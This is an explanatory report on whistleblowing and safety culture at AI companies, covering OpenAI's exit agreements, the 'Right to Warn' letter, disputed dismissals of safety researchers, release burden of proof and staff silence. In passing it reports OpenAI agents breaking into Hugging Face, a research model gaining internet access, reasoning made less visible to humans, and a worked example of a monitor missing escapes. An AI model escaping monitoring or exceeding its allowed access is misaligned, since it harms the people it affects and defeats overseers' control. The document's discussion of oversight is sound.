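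- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up payments that Congress created to reward and compensate whistleblowers.

The published exit release supports some of these allegations better than others. It required employees to get the chief operating officer's written consent before disclosing proprietary information, which included staffing, practices and even "philosophies". But it also stated that nothing in it prevented employees from giving information to a federal agency, which weakens the second allegation, at least for this document. The complaint also covered other contracts, which may have lacked this exception. Employees who signed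 the release also gave up any money they would have recovered if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. A waiver like this could discourage reporting if money matters as much to AI staff as it seemed to in the corporate fraud cases.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and require it to tell past and current staff about the violations and their right to report. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, their lawyer said the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty over the agreements since then.

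Pressure from Congress produced more visible results. In a letter to senators dated 31 July 2024, OpenAI said it had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees, which went further than its announcement in May. It had also opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" that March and written into its handbook that staff may report to any government agency. Senator Warren's office (2024) published a follow-up letter asking how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. Grassley separately asked how often employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, which would have shown whether the consent requirement affected anyone in practice.

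### A right to warn, and the case for secrecy

The open letter from 13 AI company insiders appeared on 4 June 2024, while the dispute over the exit agreements was still fresh. All four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

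1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are protected.
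4. The company will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle drew the strongest objection. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI supported whistleblower protection in some form but wrote that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will", on their own judgement. He thought leaks from frontier developers could be dangerous in themselves. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they worried about what those colleagues might later reveal.

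The letter is narrower than Achiam's phrase suggests. Its signatories agree that staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. However, the letter does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A company could declare any process adequate, but if the decision is left to the worker, much of Achiam's objection stands. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* (Saunders), signatory William Saunders describes an employee who reports a concern, gets no reply within the 30 days company policy allows, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. A fixed deadline like this leaves less to individual judgement, but it would not help the engineer in the monitoring example, whose company plans to release the model in twelve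 days.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed Achiam's prediction about meetings. She said colleagues had brought her into launch discussions because they trusted her to be reasonable, even though they knew her ethical concerns could delay or stop the launch. This shows that a company can involve people who might hold up a launch, but Askell was describing objections made inside the company, and Achiam was worried about disclosures outside it. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He preferred that a regulator receive such warnings in confidence. If no such route worked, he thought someone who saw an extreme danger should break the rules and accept the consequences.

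Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A competitor that learns how a model was trained can copy years of expensive work, and thieves who obtain the model itself can remove its safeguards. A detailed warning can also help attackers. If the engineer published exactly how the model evaded the monitoring software, other people could use the method before the company fixed the fault.

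But much confidential information carries no such danger. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation replicate a system, from the broader category of everything a company has not made public. The fact that executives released a model knowing its monitor had missed nine of fifty escapes is confidential but not a trade secret. Disclosing it would embarrass the company but would not help a rival build anything, and it would give an attacker little help if the method were left out. A confidentiality agreement as broad as OpenAI's 2024 legal release would still cover it.

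A non-disparagement clause is harder to justify, because a confidentiality agreement already protects the company's secrets. The clause adds a ban on criticism that reveals none of them. After leaving, the engineer might look at published release dates and say that the company is moving too fast. The clause could forbid that opinion even though it exposes no trade secret or weakness in the monitor. The company may fear unfair criticism from people whose former jobs give them authority, but if the criticism is false and damaging, it can usually sue for defamation without the clause.

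These clauses are easiest to defend when the worker negotiates freely and receives something new in return. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 shortly before his first vesting date, says the company offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. Mowshowitz considers this more legitimate than threatening equity that someone has already earned, but still bad public policy. When the criticism concerns a danger to the public, the people who would benefit most from hearing it have no part in the deal.

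### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Some people speak out even when it costs them a lot of equity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His first shares would have vested shortly before the company's listing in November.

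He announced his resignation on X, accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

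Coxon's sacrifice makes it unlikely that he was trying to raise the value of Anthropic's shares, but his forecast could still be wrong. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he warned about what competition would do in future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." An outside body could not have investigated that warning as a breach of Anthropic's rules.

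Coxon still held equity in OpenAI when he criticised it. Under the company's 2024 exit terms, a former employee who did that would have risked losing their equity, so his case fits OpenAI's statement that it no longer uses equity this way. His case is weaker evidence about Anthropic's exit terms, because he may not have signed a promise to avoid criticising the company, or he may have been willing to break one. Outsiders know far less about what departing staff sign at Anthropic and Google DeepMind than they learned about OpenAI from leaked documents.

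His case is also limited evidence of how strongly equity discourages warnings. He gave up shares he had not yet earned, and after only four months he had little time to start depending on them. An employee with three years of growing share value, a mortgage and a lock-up that hasn't ended would have more to lose. Even so, two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with his post while the company was preparing to go public.

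## Have AI companies dismissed people for raising safety concerns?

OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, have both dismissed people who had raised safety concerns. Unlike Jacob Coxon, who chose when to leave Anthropic and knew what he would give up, dismissed workers lose their unvested equity without any choice, and often have to argue afterwards about why they were dismissed. Four cases are well known, three at OpenAI and one at xAI. OpenAI denies that it dismissed people for raising concerns, xAI had not responded when its case became public, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the reason for dismissal in any of the four.

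### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety and on making models follow human intentions. All three had recently posted on X about the dangers of AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) includes some of their posts. On 10 September, Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. A day later, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

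The inquiry that led to the dismissals reportedly began after a news article that September described Astra, an OpenAI model whose design was said to improve its performance while making its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI suspected a leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. The security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Their messages with him were reportedly set to disappear.

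OpenAI's first public explanation was that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). It did not say what the information was. A week later the three gave their own accounts in a joint letter and in separate posts on X. The posts, reported in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), each describe a different reason for the dismissal.

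Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had also been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the joint letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). He called the stated grounds a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns.

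Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the break-in with OpenAI's permission. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He says the company put nothing in writing and gave no other reason. He answered that talking to METR was his job. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

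Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it. Wang was also known for her position on safety. She had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for pacing.

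OpenAI replied on X on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

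Korbak's account and OpenAI's can both be accurate, because he describes what the company told him and OpenAI describes what it says it found. If both are, OpenAI dismissed him without telling him part of its case against him, then described that part in general terms to a news organisation.

The two sides may also mean different things by confidential information. The researchers say they never shared any outside the company. Balesni evidently did share some material, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI may think he removed too little, or that the decision was not his to make. Without seeing the material, an outsider can't tell whether they disagree about the facts or about who has the authority to approve a document for sharing.

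On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November. By early December, no answer, lawsuit by the three or official finding appears to have become public. The Federal Trade Commission had reportedly opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic just before the dismissals, but its scope is unclear.

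### Three other disputed dismissals

Devin Kim worked on xAI's post-training team, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training. He sued in California state court in June 2026. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) summarises his complaint. Kim says he repeatedly warned company leaders that Grok's weak safeguards could lead to discriminatory behaviour and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety findings to its leadership. He mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, and accuses him of opposing safety measures and retaliating against staff who pushed for them.

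Kim wants damages and a declaration that xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, broke California labour law. Neither company had responded publicly when Mullick reported the case. Kim has a financial interest in the lawsuit and a professional interest in the subject, because he is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. No court appears to have tested his allegations yet.

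In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who led its product policy team. She had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT and had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO. There appears to be no public finding on either account.

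The oldest of the four disputes concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the OpenAI team developing ways to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear at the time what the two had supposedly leaked.

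Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview two months later, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* (2024) covers in detail. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with board members. The official reason for his dismissal was a different document, which he had sent to outside researchers about six months earlier. He described it as harmless brainstorming, shared with three people for feedback. But he says the company told him that the security memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. Mowshowitz had seen no denial of this when he wrote. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

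### Telling retaliation from discipline

A company that wants to punish a critic can usually find a rule the critic has broken, but the critic may also have committed a breach serious enough to justify discipline. Courts have their own standards of proof for telling retaliation from legitimate discipline. An outsider without access to the files can still look at the timing, the company's written reasons, how it treated similar breaches and who made the decision.

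Timing is the easiest of these to observe, but its value as evidence depends on how often the person raises concerns. Suppose a worker raises one serious concern in a year and is dismissed within the next four weeks. If the dismissal is unrelated to the concern, there is about an 8% chance that a dismissal that year would fall in those four weeks. If the company is retaliating, the chance might be 50%. The timing is then about 6.5 times as likely under retaliation, so someone who initially thought retaliation was 20% likely should now think it is about 62% likely. But if the worker raises concerns every week, any dismissal will come soon after one of them, whether or not the company is retaliating, so the estimate should stay at 20%.

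Written reasons for a dismissal are most useful when they are specific and the company recorded them before any dispute began. The worker can then respond to them, and a reviewer can check them against logs and messages. Vague or changing reasons are more suspicious, but they don't prove retaliation, because American employers generally don't have to give a reason and a cautious lawyer may advise them to say as little as possible.

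How a company treats comparable breaches is usually more revealing. If it dismisses everyone who sends internal documents to outsiders, a safety researcher who does so has little ground for complaint. If other people got a warning for the same thing, the company needs to explain the difference. This comparison can also expose a mixed motive, where the breach was real but the company chose a harsher penalty because the person had been a nuisance. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his dismissal was such a case.

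It also matters who decided to dismiss the worker and what they knew. A manager who had never heard of a warning can't have dismissed the worker for it, unless they relied on a colleague who knew about it. An executive whose project the worker had criticised is a worse judge of the worker's conduct than someone with no stake in the argument.

| Dismissed | Timing | Reason the company gave | Comparable breaches | Who decided |
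|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang | Weeks after public criticism, but also after a suspected leak | Mishandling sensitive information, without details | Not known | Not known |
| Kim | Shortly before a safety presentation, he says | None made public by June 2026 | Not known | He holds Jimmy Ba responsible |
| Beiermeister | After she opposed the plan to allow erotica | Sex discrimination | Not known | Not known |
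| Aschenbrenner | Months after he shared the document | Leaking | He says such sharing was normal | Not known |

In the October case, the timing is little evidence of OpenAI's motive, because the three had been speaking about safety for weeks. The leak inquiry is an independent explanation for why the company acted when it did. Korbak's post of 11 September also shows that he could criticise the company openly and believed that he was allowed to. Many other people in the industry had signed the letter on pacing, so if OpenAI wanted to punish opinions, there were many others it could have punished. But Balesni and Korbak mainly say that the company punished them for their contact with outside safety groups, and its tolerance of their posts doesn't rebut that claim.

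It would help to know how the security team chose these three. If it questioned everyone who knew the details of Astra's design, the inquiry looks like an ordinary search for a leak. If it started with the staff who were closest to outside safety groups, it may have chosen them because of their safety work, even if the search then found a real breach. A search of phones and access logs can uncover different problems for different people, so the three different reasons are not suspicious in themselves.

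Wang's case should be the simplest to settle. IT department records would show whether she had asked for her access to be removed, and mail server logs would show whether anyone used her account to open the inbox after she stopped needing it. OpenAI could then compare her case with those of other employees who kept access they no longer needed. For Korbak, the evidence would be his messages to METR and any instructions he had about what METR could see. The disappearing messages are harder to interpret, because they might have proved or disproved a leak, and plenty of people use the setting for privacy.

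Kim's allegations would make a strong case for retaliation if he proved them, because he describes suspicious timing and a decision maker with a motive. So far they are only his account, and xAI may have had a reason it has not made public. His lawsuit could produce better evidence than any of the other disputes, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A settlement would probably keep most of that evidence private.

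The timing of the discrimination complaint is the important fact in Beiermeister's case. It would favour OpenAI if her colleague complained before Beiermeister objected to the launch, and look worse if the complaint surfaced only afterwards, though it could still be true. Outsiders have no good way to judge the allegation itself, and companies are often right to keep such complaints private to protect the people involved.

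Aschenbrenner's case is unusual because he agrees that he shared the document. He disputes whether it was sensitive and whether the penalty was normal. The six-month gap could mean that OpenAI went looking for an offence after he had annoyed its leaders, or that it discovered the document late. A record of what the company told him about the security memo would settle the most important point, but only his recollection and the company's general denial are public.

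### Why companies enforce rules on sensitive data

OpenAI has reason to worry about leaks. A few weeks before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, police reportedly arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met (Free Press Journal). A spy could easily fool a security team that overlooked disappearing messages to outsiders whenever the sender worked on safety.

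People with good intentions can also reveal too much. Suppose the engineer whose monitoring software missed nine escapes in fifty wants METR to look at the trial logs. The logs contain details of how the model got out, which METR needs to check the fault. They also contain the addresses of internal servers, which METR doesn't need, and response times from which an expert could infer something about the model's design. The engineer deletes the addresses but doesn't think of the response times. A second person might have noticed them, so a company can reasonably require someone other than the sender to approve what goes out. But if approval takes two weeks, it will come too late for a release that is twelve days away.

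Evaluators also benefit from such rules, because a company will be more willing to show them internal records if it trusts its staff to share only what it has agreed to share. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni feared that OpenAI would instead use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI said publicly that it remained committed to bringing in third-party evaluators.

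Even a first offence may be serious, because nobody can take back a model design once a competitor has it, but a breach doesn't necessarily deserve dismissal. If the only problem was that Wang still had access to an inbox, removing the access would have solved it. Whether OpenAI's response was proportionate depends on what she did with the access and on the other violations the company says it found. OpenAI hasn't described either.

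### How an unexplained dismissal affects the people who stay

Colleagues have to decide how to behave before anyone has established why the company dismissed someone. In the earlier example, the engineer whose manager acted on one warning in five spoke up because doing so was worth $20,000 to them and had an expected cost of $14,000, including $8,000 from a 4% chance of dismissal.

Now suppose the company dismisses three outspoken colleagues and the engineer can't tell why. The engineer thinks there is an even chance that it was retaliation. They put their own risk of dismissal for speaking up at 12% if it was, and still 4% if it wasn't. The average is 8%, which raises the expected loss from dismissal to $16,000 and the total cost to $22,000. The engineer now stays silent, even though the dismissals may have been justified. A convincing explanation would have brought the cost back down to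 $14,000.

Even an engineer who fully believes the company may become more cautious. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for how he communicated with METR, but staff don't know what he did wrong, they can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to talk to evaluators as little as possible. A request to unlock a personal phone adds to this caution, since people with nothing to hide at work may still have private conversations they don't want their employer to read. Staff will probably avoid outside evaluators more than they avoid their own managers.

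In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies, the three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). Wang added that she was hearing of "vague rumors internally to discredit us". The researchers can hear from former colleagues, but they also have a reason to portray the dismissals as harmful. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of internal warnings before and after October.

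OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without revealing any secrets. It could tell each of the three in writing what they did wrong, which would expose the information only to people who already have it. It could also let the Safety and Security Committee read the investigation file and tell staff whether the evidence supports the company's explanation. Current staff would benefit most from a clear rule about what they may send to an evaluator, who has to approve it and how quickly that person must reply.

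## How do company culture and competition weaken warnings when nobody is punished?

An unexplained dismissal can frighten an engineer into silence, but warnings also lose force in companies where nobody has threatened anyone. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 and called its culture broken. Yet in his essay for *The Atlantic*, which Bloomberg quotes, he wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices".

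### Who has to prove what before a release

Before releasing a model, a company can ask whether anyone has shown that it is safe, or whether anyone has shown that it is unsafe. The two questions lead to different decisions when there is little evidence, which is usual when time is short.

Suppose a company allows its monitoring software to miss at most 5% of escapes, but the software actually misses 18%. As proof, the company accepts only a result that would turn up less than one time in twenty if the miss rate were exactly 5%. If the schedule leaves time for ten trials, an engineer who has to show that the monitor is unsafe needs at least three misses. The engineer would see that many only about 26% of the time, so the faulty monitor would pass about 74% of the time. With fifty trials, it would pass about 9% of the time. If the release team instead had to show that the monitor is safe, ten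 trials would never be enough, because they would need at least 59 trials without a miss. Whether a tight schedule makes release easier or harder therefore depends on who has to provide the proof.

Robinson's essay describes a company that mostly follows the easier rule. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026), Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

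The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* retells the essay at more length. Robinson wrote that OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but they soon failed again. A monitor raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop it, and it took two and a half hours for someone to end the run by hand. In three and a half years he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He wrote that staff were in such a rush that they rarely had a chance to consider big changes. He wanted AI companies to borrow methods from those older industries and, before building much stronger models, to learn how to make sure a model behaves safely when nobody is watching.

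There are good reasons for iterative deployment, since millions of users find faults that no test team would think of, and a company can learn from small failures early. But this works only while the failures are small enough to repair. A manager can also easily answer the engineer with nine misses in fifty by proposing to release the model and watch it closely. Each failure the company survives can then make the next one look acceptable, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

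OpenAI responded to Robinson by saying that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. A spokesperson added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The company had ended such a pause two days before the essay appeared.

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), made a similar complaint in March 2025. OpenAI had published a post about its approach to safety that discussed its cautious launch of GPT-2 in 2019. Brundage accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He objected on X that the post treated concerns as alarmist and set a burden of proof under which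 only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger would justify acting on them.

OpenAI has since changed its rules in the direction Brundage and Robinson wanted. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, but it will make little difference unless someone has the authority to reject a weak one.

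### When a safety team loses resources or standing

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised that over four years the team would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

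According to Tech Brew, an investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's actual share of computing power at about 1 to 2%, some of it on the oldest hardware. Comparing this with the promised fifth may exaggerate the shortfall. A fifth spread evenly over four years is 5% a year, or 2.5% of the new total if OpenAI's computing power had doubled in the meantime. Even by this generous calculation, the team got less than OpenAI had promised.

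Safety staff need computing power to turn a suspicion into evidence. If the engineer needs another week of trials but a product team is using the machines, the nine misses remain unexplained. A company that demands proof of danger but gives its safety staff too few machines to produce it will hear few convincing warnings, even if every manager is willing to listen.

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on long-term AGI safety had left by August 2024. He thought they had given up one by one. Gizmodo lists later losses, including Brundage and his AGI readiness team in October 2024 and the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026. Turnover is ambiguous evidence, since AI researchers change jobs often and rivals recruit them. Leike, for example, went to Anthropic to do similar work. But a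 new safety lead needs time to learn whose objections to take seriously, and a warning can get lost when the person handling it leaves.

The most recent reorganisation is disputed. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The technology news site TNW repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment. A spokesperson then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the denial and notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

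Separate senior staff within OpenAI's existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

TNW fairly explains why the reorganisation might be an improvement. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, while a specialist who sits with the engineers can get a fault repaired the same day. The drawback is that no single team sees the whole picture. The engineer's nine misses are relevant to cyber risk, because the model reached the internet, and also to the risk that a future model might try to escape. Each specialist could reasonably assume that the other was dealing with them. Early that August, after the reorganisation, OpenAI did slow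 down its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. Someone there could still stop a model, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

### Review before publication

Some findings reach outsiders only if the company agrees to publish them. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. According to *WIRED*, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter, he had concluded that it had become hard to publish high-quality research there. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. The four people said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy, and at least one other team member had left partly for this reason.

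Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems, because it was the one putting AI into the world. OpenAI also told *WIRED* that it had expanded the scope of its economic research. Cunningham declined to comment, so this account of his message relies on other people's descriptions.

When Brundage resigned a year earlier, in October 2024, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. He accepted that a company needs some limits on publishing and had helped write OpenAI's. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial. Obsolete's *End of an Era* covers the story in detail.

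A company's internal review can mislead the public even if every published sentence is true. Suppose the company's economists complete ten studies; five find that AI harms workers and five find that it helps them. If reviewers approve four of the favorable studies but keep returning the unfavorable ones for more work until only two are published, readers will see twice as many good results as bad ones. Each request for another check may have been reasonable, because unfavorable findings attract more scrutiny and the company will suffer if they are wrong. But the reviewers should have checked the favorable findings equally hard.

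Cunningham's case concerns jobs and wages, so it is only indirect evidence about safety research. OpenAI has published some very unwelcome safety findings, and it described the Hugging Face break-in publicly at a security conference. By then, however, the victim already knew that something had happened, and a company can much more easily delay a study that nobody outside has heard of.

### Rivalry and belief in the mission

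The founders of OpenAI and then Anthropic presented their companies as safer developers of a technology that others would develop recklessly. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that market incentives then co-opted both companies. An employee who still shares the founders' belief can find good reasons to keep quiet. If the company delays a model, a less careful rival gets ahead. Publicly embarrassing the company also helps that rival, and if the employee resigns, someone less worried gets the job.

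Each of these claims may be true. But people at the rival company can reason the same way, and then both companies hurry to keep the other from winning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the race a "very risky gamble" in a post reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025). He argued that even if one company wants to be responsible, others may cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to speed up.

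Belief in the mission can also lead people to save their influence for a more important decision. Suppose the engineer thinks a warning about the monitor has a 5% chance of success. They also expect a decision next year that matters five times as much. They will have a 10% chance of changing that decision if colleagues trust them, but only 8% if they have become known for delaying launches. Speaking now gains 5% of one unit of value and loses 2% of five units, which is twice as much, so the engineer waits. Next year an even more capable model will be on the way, and the engineer will have the same reason to stay silent.

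The calculation reverses if a sound objection earns people more trust, as Amanda Askell's account of launch discussions at Anthropic suggests it can.

There is little direct evidence of this kind of self-restraint, because people who keep quiet out of loyalty seldom say so. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, came close to saying so when he resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

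Employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Similar worries had already been reported in March 2024, when a co-author of a report for the US government told *TIME* that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate" (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*).

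### Open alarm and private silence

AI company staff nevertheless discuss catastrophe more openly than people in almost any other industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the letter on pacing. They asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, kept his post after he publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported this estimate and his view that current models were low-risk.

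OpenAI's leadership has also brought in people who are worried about AI's risks. Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment research, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026 and took a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. According to 华尔街见闻, he wrote at the time that AI's rapid acceleration carried a serious risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

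OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds, a large improvement on the two and a half hours in Robinson's account. Eleven days is a long time in this industry, so the pause is good evidence that OpenAI will delay valuable work for safety. But the pause came after the model had gained access, and an engineer who warns that a model might do so has a harder case to make.

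People can speak openly about extinction risk and still keep quiet about a failed test. They can estimate the risk of extinction without revealing a secret, accusing a colleague or delaying a release. Chief executives make similar statements, and no test next week can prove the estimate wrong. The finding that a monitor missed nine escapes in fifty is confidential, and reporting it would embarrass a team and could delay a release. The finding could also be wrong. The engineer may be the only person who has seen the logs, and would then have to speak up alone, unlike the 1,300 signatories.

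The public record fits this explanation fairly well. When the 13 insiders published their open letter in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they offered few details. But confidentiality agreements could also explain the lack of public detail, even if staff spoke freely inside the company. The two OpenAI employees who complained to executives about monitoring were very specific, and outsiders know about their complaints only because The New York Times saw their emails.

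A survey could separate the two explanations by asking the same employees whether they discuss AI risk openly and whether they have withheld a specific fault from a manager. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the closest survey so far, by Movchan Agency. Of the AI workers surveyed, 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because raising a concern felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. Yet 72% would support a memorandum to pause the development of AI capabilities.

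The explanation predicts this combination of support for a pause and silence in meetings. But the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who stayed silent about an inflated sales figure counts towards the 82%. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many safety warnings go unvoiced at OpenAI or Anthropic.

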